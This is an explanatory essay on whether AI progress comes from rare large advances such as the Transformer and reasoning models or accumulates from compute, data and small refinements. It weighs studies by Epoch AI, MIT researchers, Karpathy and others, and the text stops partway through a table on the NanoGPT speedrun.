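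### What could cause a rhythm?

The five-year pattern would be more believable if it had a plausible cause. New chips are one candidate because they make larger networks practical, but Nvidia has released a new generation of data-centre chips roughly every two years, not every five. The milestones also didn't closely follow new chips. The card that trained AlexNet had been on sale for almost two years, and Nvidia had announced the chip used for the Transformer more than a year before the paper.

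A better candidate is the time it takes to exploit a method. Image recognition fits this quite well, since contest entries had little room left to improve within five years of AlexNet's win. If every method's returns diminished after about five years, researchers would start looking for a replacement about that often.

The Transformer does not fit a five-year cycle. It has been in use for more than nine years, and Vaswani and colleagues developed it while working on translation, not because progress on image networks had run out. ChatGPT came from exploiting the Transformer, so on this view it belongs in the middle of a cycle, not at the start of a new one.

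Alexander also argues that developers spent most of the five years from the Transformer to ChatGPT scaling up. Now that they have the computing power, he says, they could apply a new method at full size almost at once. If he is right, the conditions that produced that five-year gap no longer exist.

He also gives a reason why the average time between advances might stay about the same. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but more people join the search, and in practice the two effects roughly cancel out. (For AI he expects faster progress, because the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace.) This argument supports a constant average rate, which a Poisson process also has, but it doesn't imply that the events are evenly spaced.

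The economists' models offer more specific mechanisms. In Reiner Franke's model, the length of the waves depends on how long the equipment that embodies each innovation stays in use. In Chol-Won Li's, technologies based on one scientific discovery bring diminishing returns until a new discovery restarts the process. Both could apply to AI in principle, with data centres as the equipment and architectures as the discoveries, but nothing in either model implies a five-year cycle.

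Silverberg and Doris Lehnert built what may be the most useful model for AI. In it, innovations arrive at random, as a Poisson process, and each spreads gradually through the economy as companies invest in it. The simulated economy still shows long swings, mostly of 40 to 60 years, but without a strict period. Random advances followed by slow investment can thus produce what looks like a wave. In AI, methods might arrive at random while the spending and public excitement that follow them rise and fall over years, as they did in the booms and winters before 2012.

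## The view that a few large advances carry most of the progress

The few-leaps view holds that rare, large advances account for most of the progress in AI, but not that they arrive on a schedule. Several prominent researchers hold some version of it. The most direct evidence for it comes from experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on which changes made language models more efficient to train.

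### What three researchers think is missing

Sutskever helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Researchers tried one idea after another until GPT-3 and the scaling laws showed that developers could reliably get better results from a fixed recipe by increasing compute, data and network size together. Companies loved this because it was a low-risk way to spend money, while research might not produce a discovery. Sutskever thought the age of scaling was ending. Pretraining would eventually run out of data, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said the field was going back to research, "just with big computers".

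He also thinks progress is now limited by ideas rather than compute. In the 1990s researchers had good ideas but lacked the computers to prove them. By 2025 compute was plentiful, and he said there were more companies than ideas. As evidence, he points to how little hardware the major advances needed. AlexNet used two graphics cards, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he compared to about two chips from 2025.

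Sutskever thinks current models most lack the ability to generalise as people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that another student who does very well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He said he had ideas about how to fix this but could not discuss them, and he expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He predicted that existing methods would go some distance and then "peter out". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that they would keep delivering improvements but that something important would still be missing.

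LeCun thinks human-level AI needs a different kind of architecture. In a 2022 position paper he argued that an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how the machine's own actions would change things, so that the machine can plan. Training a network to predict every pixel of a video wastes computation on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts a scene into a more abstract list of numbers and predicts only those numbers. He considers language models useful but thinks they won't lead to human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

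Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gives scaling more credit. He said in late 2025 that companies should push it as far as it will go, and that one or two more advances as big as the Transformer would probably be needed as well. The abilities he finds lacking include learning continually from experience and planning over long periods. He said his company divides its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas.

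Investors have backed the search for new methods. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 new research labs that had raised a total of $23 billion within two years, although fewer than 35% had a commercial product. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is one of the best funded. LeCun also left Meta to start a company, so both men have a financial interest in the idea that the leading companies lack something essential.

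Patel put the main difficulty to Sutskever. The Transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, so how would a small laboratory with 50 ideas know which was the next Transformer? Sutskever agreed about the history but said that his company had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else. In July 2026 the company made a deal with Nvidia for about ten times more compute. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". The company had not yet released a notable model or paper, so outsiders could not check this claim.

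These are forecasts about what AI still needs. Researchers have also tried to measure how much of its past progress came from a few advances, which is a separate question.

### Measuring an advance in compute

Researchers usually measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. If an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 100, the gain is 10.

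Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the combined gain from all improvements in pretraining. They fitted a scaling law to results from about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets. In their formula, better methods act like extra parameters and data that grow by a fixed percentage each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain was about 22,000-fold.

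Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. They saw no gain of even 10,000 in their data, although they would hardly expect to, since few early researchers trained very large models. The trend also looks smooth partly because they used a formula with a fixed yearly rate of improvement, which cannot show individual leaps. When they allowed the rate to change once, they found a pronounced difference only if the change came at the start of 2017, a few months before the Transformer, but they warned that their data were too noisy for a sensitive test.

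They also estimated that the Transformer needed 7.2 times less compute than older architectures to reach the same loss, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. The few-leaps view looks weak on these figures, because the field's most famous advance accounts for only about 20% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

However, their formula gave the Transformer almost the same advantage at every size, with values of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues suspected this might understate its value, since the Transformer may also have made it easier to use more compute productively. They recommended experiments as a better way to measure individual innovations.

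### The MIT experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such experiments on a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one part at a time with an older or simpler version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on web text. This is a very low standard, at which a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%.

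| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) instead of a simple one (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotating position encodings instead of the 2017 waves | 1.44 |
| A newer function for each neuron to apply (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
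| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05 |

No single change was worth a factor of two, and their combined effect was smaller than the table suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the improvements at once, the model needed only 1.33 times more compute, whereas multiplying the separate effects gives 3.55 times. They compare reversing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't fit the engine. Removing one improvement on its own therefore exaggerates its contribution.

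They also trained an LSTM, which needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the same loss. This figure covers both the change of architecture and the later refinements. Other studies suggest further gains by factors of about 2 from mixture-of-experts, 3 from better data and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these would give a total gain of about 76 times, and 22,000 is still about 290 times larger than that.

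### An advance that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by arguing that some advances are worth more at larger scales. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each. With the minimum possible loss set at 1.9, the curves were

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

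The smaller coefficient favours the LSTM, but the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in *C* nearly doubles the gain. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

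The refinements since 2017, by contrast, made little difference to the exponent. A "Retro" Transformer with four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. Changing the rule for adjusting the weights also had little effect.

They found one other advance whose value depends on scale, and it was a better way to use compute rather than a change to the network's design. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *T* operations, where *N* is the size of the model and *T* is the amount of text, so a developer with more compute must decide how much to increase each. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formulas implied a model about five times larger and slightly less than twice as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow about threefold. The 2020 formulas were wrong partly because Kaplan and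 colleagues had used small models. At modest scales the two approaches give similar results, but at very large scales the older one wastes a great deal of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. (Two advances worth 10 each make 100 together, and each deserves half of the credit.)

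| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the small refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that the study attributes to advances that grow with scale. The Transformer alone accounts for the 72%, which is the strongest quantitative support for the few-leaps view. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare architecture changes.

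The Chinchilla result fits that description less well. Its 3.7-fold gain is not much larger than the doubling assumed for mixture-of-experts, and it corrected advice that was only two years old. Few lists of breakthroughs include it. In effect, the study found one very large advance and several modest ones, so it does not show how often large advances occur.

The growing gap also helps explain why the Transformer's importance took time to emerge. A test on a small problem would have shown a useful improvement of the kind that appears every year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more generally that limits on compute make such advances harder to discover as well as harder to use. This weakens Sutskever's point about AlexNet's two graphics cards, because although a few chips may be enough to invent a method, it can take many more to find out that it matters.

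### Exponential progress or none

If the benefit of an advance grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose that developers invented nothing after 2017 and only trained Transformers with more compute each year. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow as the models did. A researcher who compared each new model with an LSTM would therefore measure a rising compute-equivalent gain, and might mistake it for a steady arrival of new methods.

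Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of Transformers with mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2. Both measurements are correct, but only the second compares the new models with the best alternative a developer would have had.

Growth in compute could explain how leaps in method fit with the smooth curves of progress over time. The compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, which would have spread the benefit of a single leap evenly over many years.

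But the Transformer's gain reached 352 only because developers kept spending more on compute. At 2017 compute, it would have stayed near 77. The study suggests that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to only a factor of 20. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement over ten years predicted by Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power about every two years. A supporter of the cumulative view can therefore attribute part of the Transformer's 72% share to compute. The experiments cannot settle how to divide the credit, because the gain required both the architecture and the spending.

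### How far to trust the estimate

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figure extrapolates to about 60,000 times that much compute. GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they didn't. The Transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their combined share is less sensitive to these changes than the total. Their estimate of the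 total is 3,360, but the true figure is probably somewhere in the hundreds to tens of thousands.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. To make the comparison fair, the team tuned both kinds of network in the same way, used a one-layer LSTM because a two-layer version did worse, and omitted dropout, an older practice, after finding that it hurt. Better settings might still have narrowed the gap. But the models read only 128 tokens at a time, and Transformers probably gain most over recurrent networks on longer texts, so the experiments may equally have understated the Transformer's advantage.

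Earlier estimates of the Transformer's gain vary just as widely. To support their own estimate of a 77-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 60-fold gain from Ho and colleagues, whose own estimate was 7.2-fold. Ho and colleagues were quoting a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which compared a Transformer with a 2014 recurrent translation system on one English–French test.

The study's total of 3,360 is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 the team set out to explain. The missing factor could be real progress that the team did not test. It ran no experiments on data or tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and left both out of the total because the estimates were so uncertain. Factors of 3 for data and 1.7 for tokenizers would close most of the gap. In a critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Whitfill argues that the 22,000 may itself be about ten times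 too high, because the models with the best methods also tended to have the most compute. In that case, the study's total would more than account for the corrected figure.

The figure for mixture-of-experts could change the shares too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis from a research organisation, cites two studies suggesting that the method's advantage also grows with scale. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. Replacing the assumed 2 with 7 would raise the total to about 11,800 and reduce the Transformer's share from 72% to about 63%. Mixture-of-experts would then be a second big advance, also from 2017, when Shazeer's team applied it to LSTMs.

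### Reasoning models as another leap

Gundlach and colleagues measured only pretraining and stopped at 2023, so they missed the most obvious candidate for a new large advance, reasoning models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

Developers make a reasoning model by further training a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. A program grades the answer, and training makes every step in a successful attempt more likely and every step in a failed attempt less likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, whereas in RLHF it depends on whether people would like the answer. The trained model also spends longer on each question when someone uses it.

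Models learn slowly with this method. Sutskever told Patel that a model may take thousands of steps before it gets any signal about whether its approach was working. He expects developers to add a value function, which estimates partway through whether an attempt is going well. A model must also solve some of the problems at the start, or there are no successes to reinforce. Forethought infers from this that the method probably works better at larger scales, much as the Transformer does, but notes that nobody has measured this effect cleanly.

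In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models by calculating how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their scores on a test, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. For a set of very difficult science questions, this was about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on.

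They repeated the calculation with two mathematics tests and several other models. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they treated as the same model before and after reasoning training, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100. The central estimate for both companies' models was about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute developers used.

About half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Ho and Berg could separate the two because users can turn off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text per question, and training compute doesn't include that extra computation.

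Ho and Berg called their method "quite suspicious" in several respects. They had few data points, and they had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. They also ignored other improvements in methods, which could have made the estimate too low. The gain also varied by task. About 10% of the tests that Epoch AI tracks showed no improvement, and models made little progress in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. The largest gains came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

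Ho and Berg concluded that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, at least on these tests. That holds if the Transformer was worth 7.2, as Ho and colleagues estimated, but not if it was worth 77 or 352. The comparison also mixes units, because the gain from reasoning is in test scores and the gain from the Transformer is in how well a model predicts text. Forethought considers reasoning training probably the largest single advance of the last few years. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* is more reserved, and treats it as a continuation of earlier innovations that did not radically change how companies divide their compute between developing models and serving users.

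Progress after o1 fits the few-leaps pattern but was much faster. Between o1 and its successor o3, OpenAI increased the compute for reasoning training about tenfold within months. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expected that pace to slow, perhaps within a year, once reasoning training used as much compute as the largest training runs. A similar scale-up of the Transformer had taken five years or more. The pace of improvement on a broad index of tests also nearly doubled after April 2024, which Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* only loosely links to reasoning models.

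ChatGPT's developers reported that it scored about the same on standard tests as the models just before it, which implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. Reasoning models are therefore a better candidate than ChatGPT for the next large change of method after the Transformer.

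## The view that progress accumulates from compute, data and small improvements

The cumulative view explains the same history without relying on rare leaps. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave a popular version of it on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI progress will come in waves* (Dixit, 2025), he compared the competition in AI with the Manhattan Project but expected continuous, compounding gains instead of one final leap. The "waves" in the headline therefore mean continuing progress, not a regular cycle. Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use to train their models, so Huang has a commercial interest in the idea that steady investment pays off.

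### Compute and the bitter lesson

The best-known argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building researchers' understanding of a problem into a program improves results immediately, but it also makes the program more complicated and harder to run at a larger scale. As computation gets cheaper, a simpler program that can use all of it eventually overtakes the one with built-in knowledge.

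Sutton gives four examples:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to program human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat entries that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, in a 1970s competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored.
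- In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT.

Sutton's essay supports the cumulative view less than people often assume, because it argues about which methods work best and doesn't claim that methods are unimportant. Sutton says that building in human knowledge proved a waste of time once computing power had grown enormously and "a means was found" to use it. In each of his examples the means was a change of method, and he describes the outcome as "breakthrough progress". AlexNet fits this pattern well, and it is also the standard example of a leap. Even his vision example keeps some human knowledge, since convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

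### How training compute grew

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence range of 3.7 to 4.6. At 4.1-fold a year, compute grows more than a thousandfold every five years. Epoch AI's newer analysis of 428 models gives an annual rate of 4.4 in its headline and 4.7 in its detailed results.

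Growth this fast would make any year's models look very different from those of five years earlier, even if nobody invented anything in between. Someone who checked on the field every five years would see a transformation each time, whichever year they started.

Training compute has grown fairly smoothly. Across notable models, curves with a sudden jump or a change of speed did not fit clearly better than steady exponential growth. For the ten largest models at any time, growth slowed around 2018 from more than fivefold a year to about fourfold. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used much less compute than was available, and that developers caught up once they realised that larger networks worked better. Extending the fourfold rate from GPT-3 would have predicted a largest model of 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2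 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The three milestones fit this trend unevenly. The last column of the table starts from AlexNet and applies growth of 4.1-fold a year.

| Model | Date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Steady growth from AlexNet would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3.5, behind ChatGPT | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²³ |

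From AlexNet to GPT-3.5, training compute grew about 4.6-fold a year, close to the general trend. By Epoch AI's estimate, the Transformer used about 50 times less than the trend would suggest. The 2017 paper's own estimate is three times higher, which would still put it about 15 times below the trend. The Transformer, which changed methods the most of the three, therefore owed the least to unusually large amounts of compute.

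Sutton attributes the growth in compute to the falling cost of computation, which would have happened whatever AI researchers did. But Moore's law multiplies computing power by only about 11 in seven years, while growth of 4.1-fold a year multiplies it by about 19,000. Epoch AI attributes most of the increase to higher spending. Companies spent more because they expected the methods to make it worthwhile, so the growth in compute was partly a result of AlexNet and its successors.

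Epoch AI estimates that larger scale accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. Any such division is uncertain, because the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, so the resulting gains came partly from scale and partly from the architecture.

### Old algorithms and new datasets

Supporters of the data argument think researchers usually have adequate methods long before they have the data to make them work. Alexander Wissner-Gross argued this in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short Edge essay from before the Transformer. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

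| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet approaches human accuracy on ImageNet | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
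| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

When the advances came, the algorithms had been available for about eighteen years on average and the datasets for less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of datasets might have held the advances back, and that researchers could speed up breakthroughs by building better ones.

Wissner-Gross chose the six cases after they had succeeded. He included no large datasets that failed to produce a breakthrough, so the table cannot show how often a new dataset leads to one.

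He also dated algorithms by their earliest version but some datasets by their latest edition. Watson's collection of documents, for example, counts as one year old because IBM used a recent copy of Wikipedia and similar sources. He describes every program except Deep Blue as using a "variant" of the old algorithm, and the changes may have been what mattered. GoogLeNet had 22 layers, and its algorithm counts as 25 years old only because LeCun's small character-reading networks date from 1989. Dating it from AlexNet would make it two years old.

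The ImageNet contest is a direct test of this view. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 had the same dataset as AlexNet's team but did far worse with hand-designed features, so the data, though necessary for AlexNet's result, did not produce it alone.

Deep Blue's victory can support different theories of progress. Wissner-Gross attributes it to a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, while Sutton attributes it to search on special hardware. The program used all three, and neither writer tries to separate their effects.

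### Four breakthroughs and four sources of data

The AI researcher Jack Morris extended the data argument to modern language models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a 2025 reprint of his essay. He lists four breakthroughs and says that each one let researchers use a new source of data at scale for the first time:

- AlexNet opened up ImageNet.
- The Transformer opened up the text of the web.
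- RLHF opened up human judgements about which answers are good.
- Reasoning models opened up "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, which can check a model's answers.

Morris thinks the methods behind all four breakthroughs existed by the 1990s. He therefore expects the next one to come from a new source of data, perhaps online video or robots' cameras and sensors, rather than from a new type of network.

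He argues that architecture matters less than data, citing a project in which researchers spent about a year adapting a different architecture, a state-space model, to do the work of a BERT-like Transformer. After hundreds of adjustments, it performed about as well on the same data. He concludes that each dataset limits what any model can learn from it. But the project compared two successful architectures, so it doesn't show that an older, weaker one would have reached the same limit.

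Morris's own wording also points to a role for methods, since he says that the Transformer "unlocked" training on the internet. Wissner-Gross's 2005 example makes the point more clearly. Google's translation system used more than 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, about six times as many as GPT-3. Developers had long been able to collect text in enormous quantities. By 2020 they also had a method that kept improving as it read more of it. (Whether another architecture could have done the same is a separate question.)

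Morris's account is also only partly cumulative. Morris describes four new sources of data, each followed by a rush to exploit it. This looks much like the view that progress comes in a few leaps, with new datasets in place of new architectures.

### Better data against better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han separately measured the effects of model recipes and training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a Transformer and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. They trained a model with each recipe on each collection, for a total of 49 combinations.

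Patel and Han scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because the models were trained on different text and comparing their losses would not have been fair. They then calculated how much compute each improvement saved. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, progress in data from 2019 to 2025 saved a factor of 12.0 in compute, and progress in recipes saved a factor of 3.7.

The oldest text collection, from 2019, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, from 2025, drew on copies of the whole web, and its creators trained a program to predict which pages would make a model better.

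The gains from data and the recipe overlap considerably, although Patel and Han concluded that they were mostly independent. They reasoned that adding separate effects for data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in test scores. If the gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. But the 2025 recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is little more than the 12-fold gain from data alone.

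The experiment was also small. The largest budget was about 30,000 times less than GPT-3's, and several of its limitations favour data:

- A small model has little capacity, so it matters a great deal which pages it reads. A large model can learn from mediocre text too, and strict filtering may leave it with so little that it has to read the same pages many times.
- Many changes to models help more at large scale or with long texts, which the experiment did not test.
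- The recipes start with GPT-2, so the comparison leaves out the change from recurrent networks to the Transformer.

Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main value was to make larger training runs possible by keeping the calculations stable and fitting them into the available memory. If so, a measure of compute saved would miss most of that value.

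The choice of tests also matters. Training on one collection, the Pile, gave worse results than training on the older Reddit-based text, probably because the Pile included patents, legal opinions and computer code that helped little with multiple-choice questions in English. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar point about two well-known open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably retains more information from old, obscure forum posts, but no test measures that. Some of what looks like progress is therefore better preparation for the tests that people use.

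Epoch AI accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of what looks like improvement in methods might be improvement in data. It adds that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. If both are right, the data argument weakens the third part of the cumulative view, that a steady flow of small improvements produces much of the progress.

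### Thirty-three years of improvements to one network

In 2022, the researcher Andrej Karpathy tested small improvements by rebuilding the character-reading network that LeCun and his colleagues had published in 1989. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 pictures of handwritten digits, each 16 × 16 pixels. Training originally took three days on a workstation, but only 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. Because the original pictures had probably not survived, he made a substitute set from a later collection. His version got 4.09% of 2,007 test pictures wrong, compared with 5.00% in the 1989 paper.

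Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Passes through the training pictures | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| The 1989 design | 23 | 4.09% |
| A logarithmic loss, as in AlexNet | 23 | 4.38% |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting the pictures by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
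| Dropout, with ReLU instead of tanh | 80 | 1.59% |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors without making the network larger, although training took almost four times as long. More data also helped. After training on 50,000 pictures, about seven times as many as before, the 1989 design had an error rate of 2.74% and the modern version had one of 1.25%.

Shifting the pictures, which is arguably a way of making more data, removed 39% of the remaining errors, and dropout with ReLU removed 27%. The logarithmic loss added five errors, which could easily be chance. Karpathy judged every change on the same test pictures, so the final error is probably slightly too low.

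After these changes he ran out of easy gains. A small Transformer for images, with about the same number of parameters, could not match the old design. He thought several other famous advances, such as ResNet's shortcut connections, mattered only for much larger networks. Even with modern methods, a researcher in 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

Karpathy concluded that little had changed in 33 years except size. Researchers still built layers of neurons and trained them with backpropagation, but the largest image datasets held roughly 100 million times more pixel data, and networks had up to a million times more parameters. This is good evidence for the cumulative view of image recognition, where the basic design stayed the same, but weaker evidence for that view of language, where the Transformer replaced an older architecture.

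### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less compute later image networks needed to match AlexNet. They trained well-known designs until each reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of their own copy of AlexNet, and counted the operations this took. The table lists the designs that set a new record for the fewest operations.

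| Network | Year | Compute saved, compared with AlexNet | Compared with the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 times | 2.6 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 times | 1.9 times |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 2018 | 25 times | 1.2 times |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 times | 1.8 times |

By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. Hernandez and Brown credit changes including sparser connections between neurons, normalisation, ResNet's shortcuts, automated searches for better designs, and choosing a suitable network size.

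This is reasonable evidence that small improvements add up, though the progress was uneven. GoogLeNet accounts for 39% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and its record stood until 2017. The total also depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also gave every network except AlexNet a smoother schedule for adjusting its weights, which alone often improved measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

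A more basic limitation is that the measurement begins with AlexNet. It shows how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, but not how much the older methods would have needed. Hernandez and Brown think the gains that first make something possible are probably the larger part of progress, and suggest they might be worth a factor of 100 or more. The record looks gradual partly because it leaves out the leap at the start. The roughly 60-fold gain they measured from the Transformer in translation took only three years.

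Hernandez and Brown also mention progress in other kinds of software. In one test, programs for a common class of planning and scheduling problems doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. The test's designer headed a company that sold such programs, so he had a reason to show rapid progress. They add that the curve is smooth partly because it combines 1,892 different problems. Such averages can hide sudden advances on individual problems, as can broad indexes of AI performance.

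### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed public record of small improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors race to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The code for every record-setting run is public.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Shallow changes included updating a software library, and moderate changes needed some expertise. Deep changes were new ideas or unexpected uses of old ones, and breakthroughs were new research that others widely adopted. METR gives a combined speed-up for shallow and moderate changes,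 which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the rest. The shares in the table are calculated from logarithms and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Classification | Type of change | Speed-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow and moderate | 21 times | 89% |
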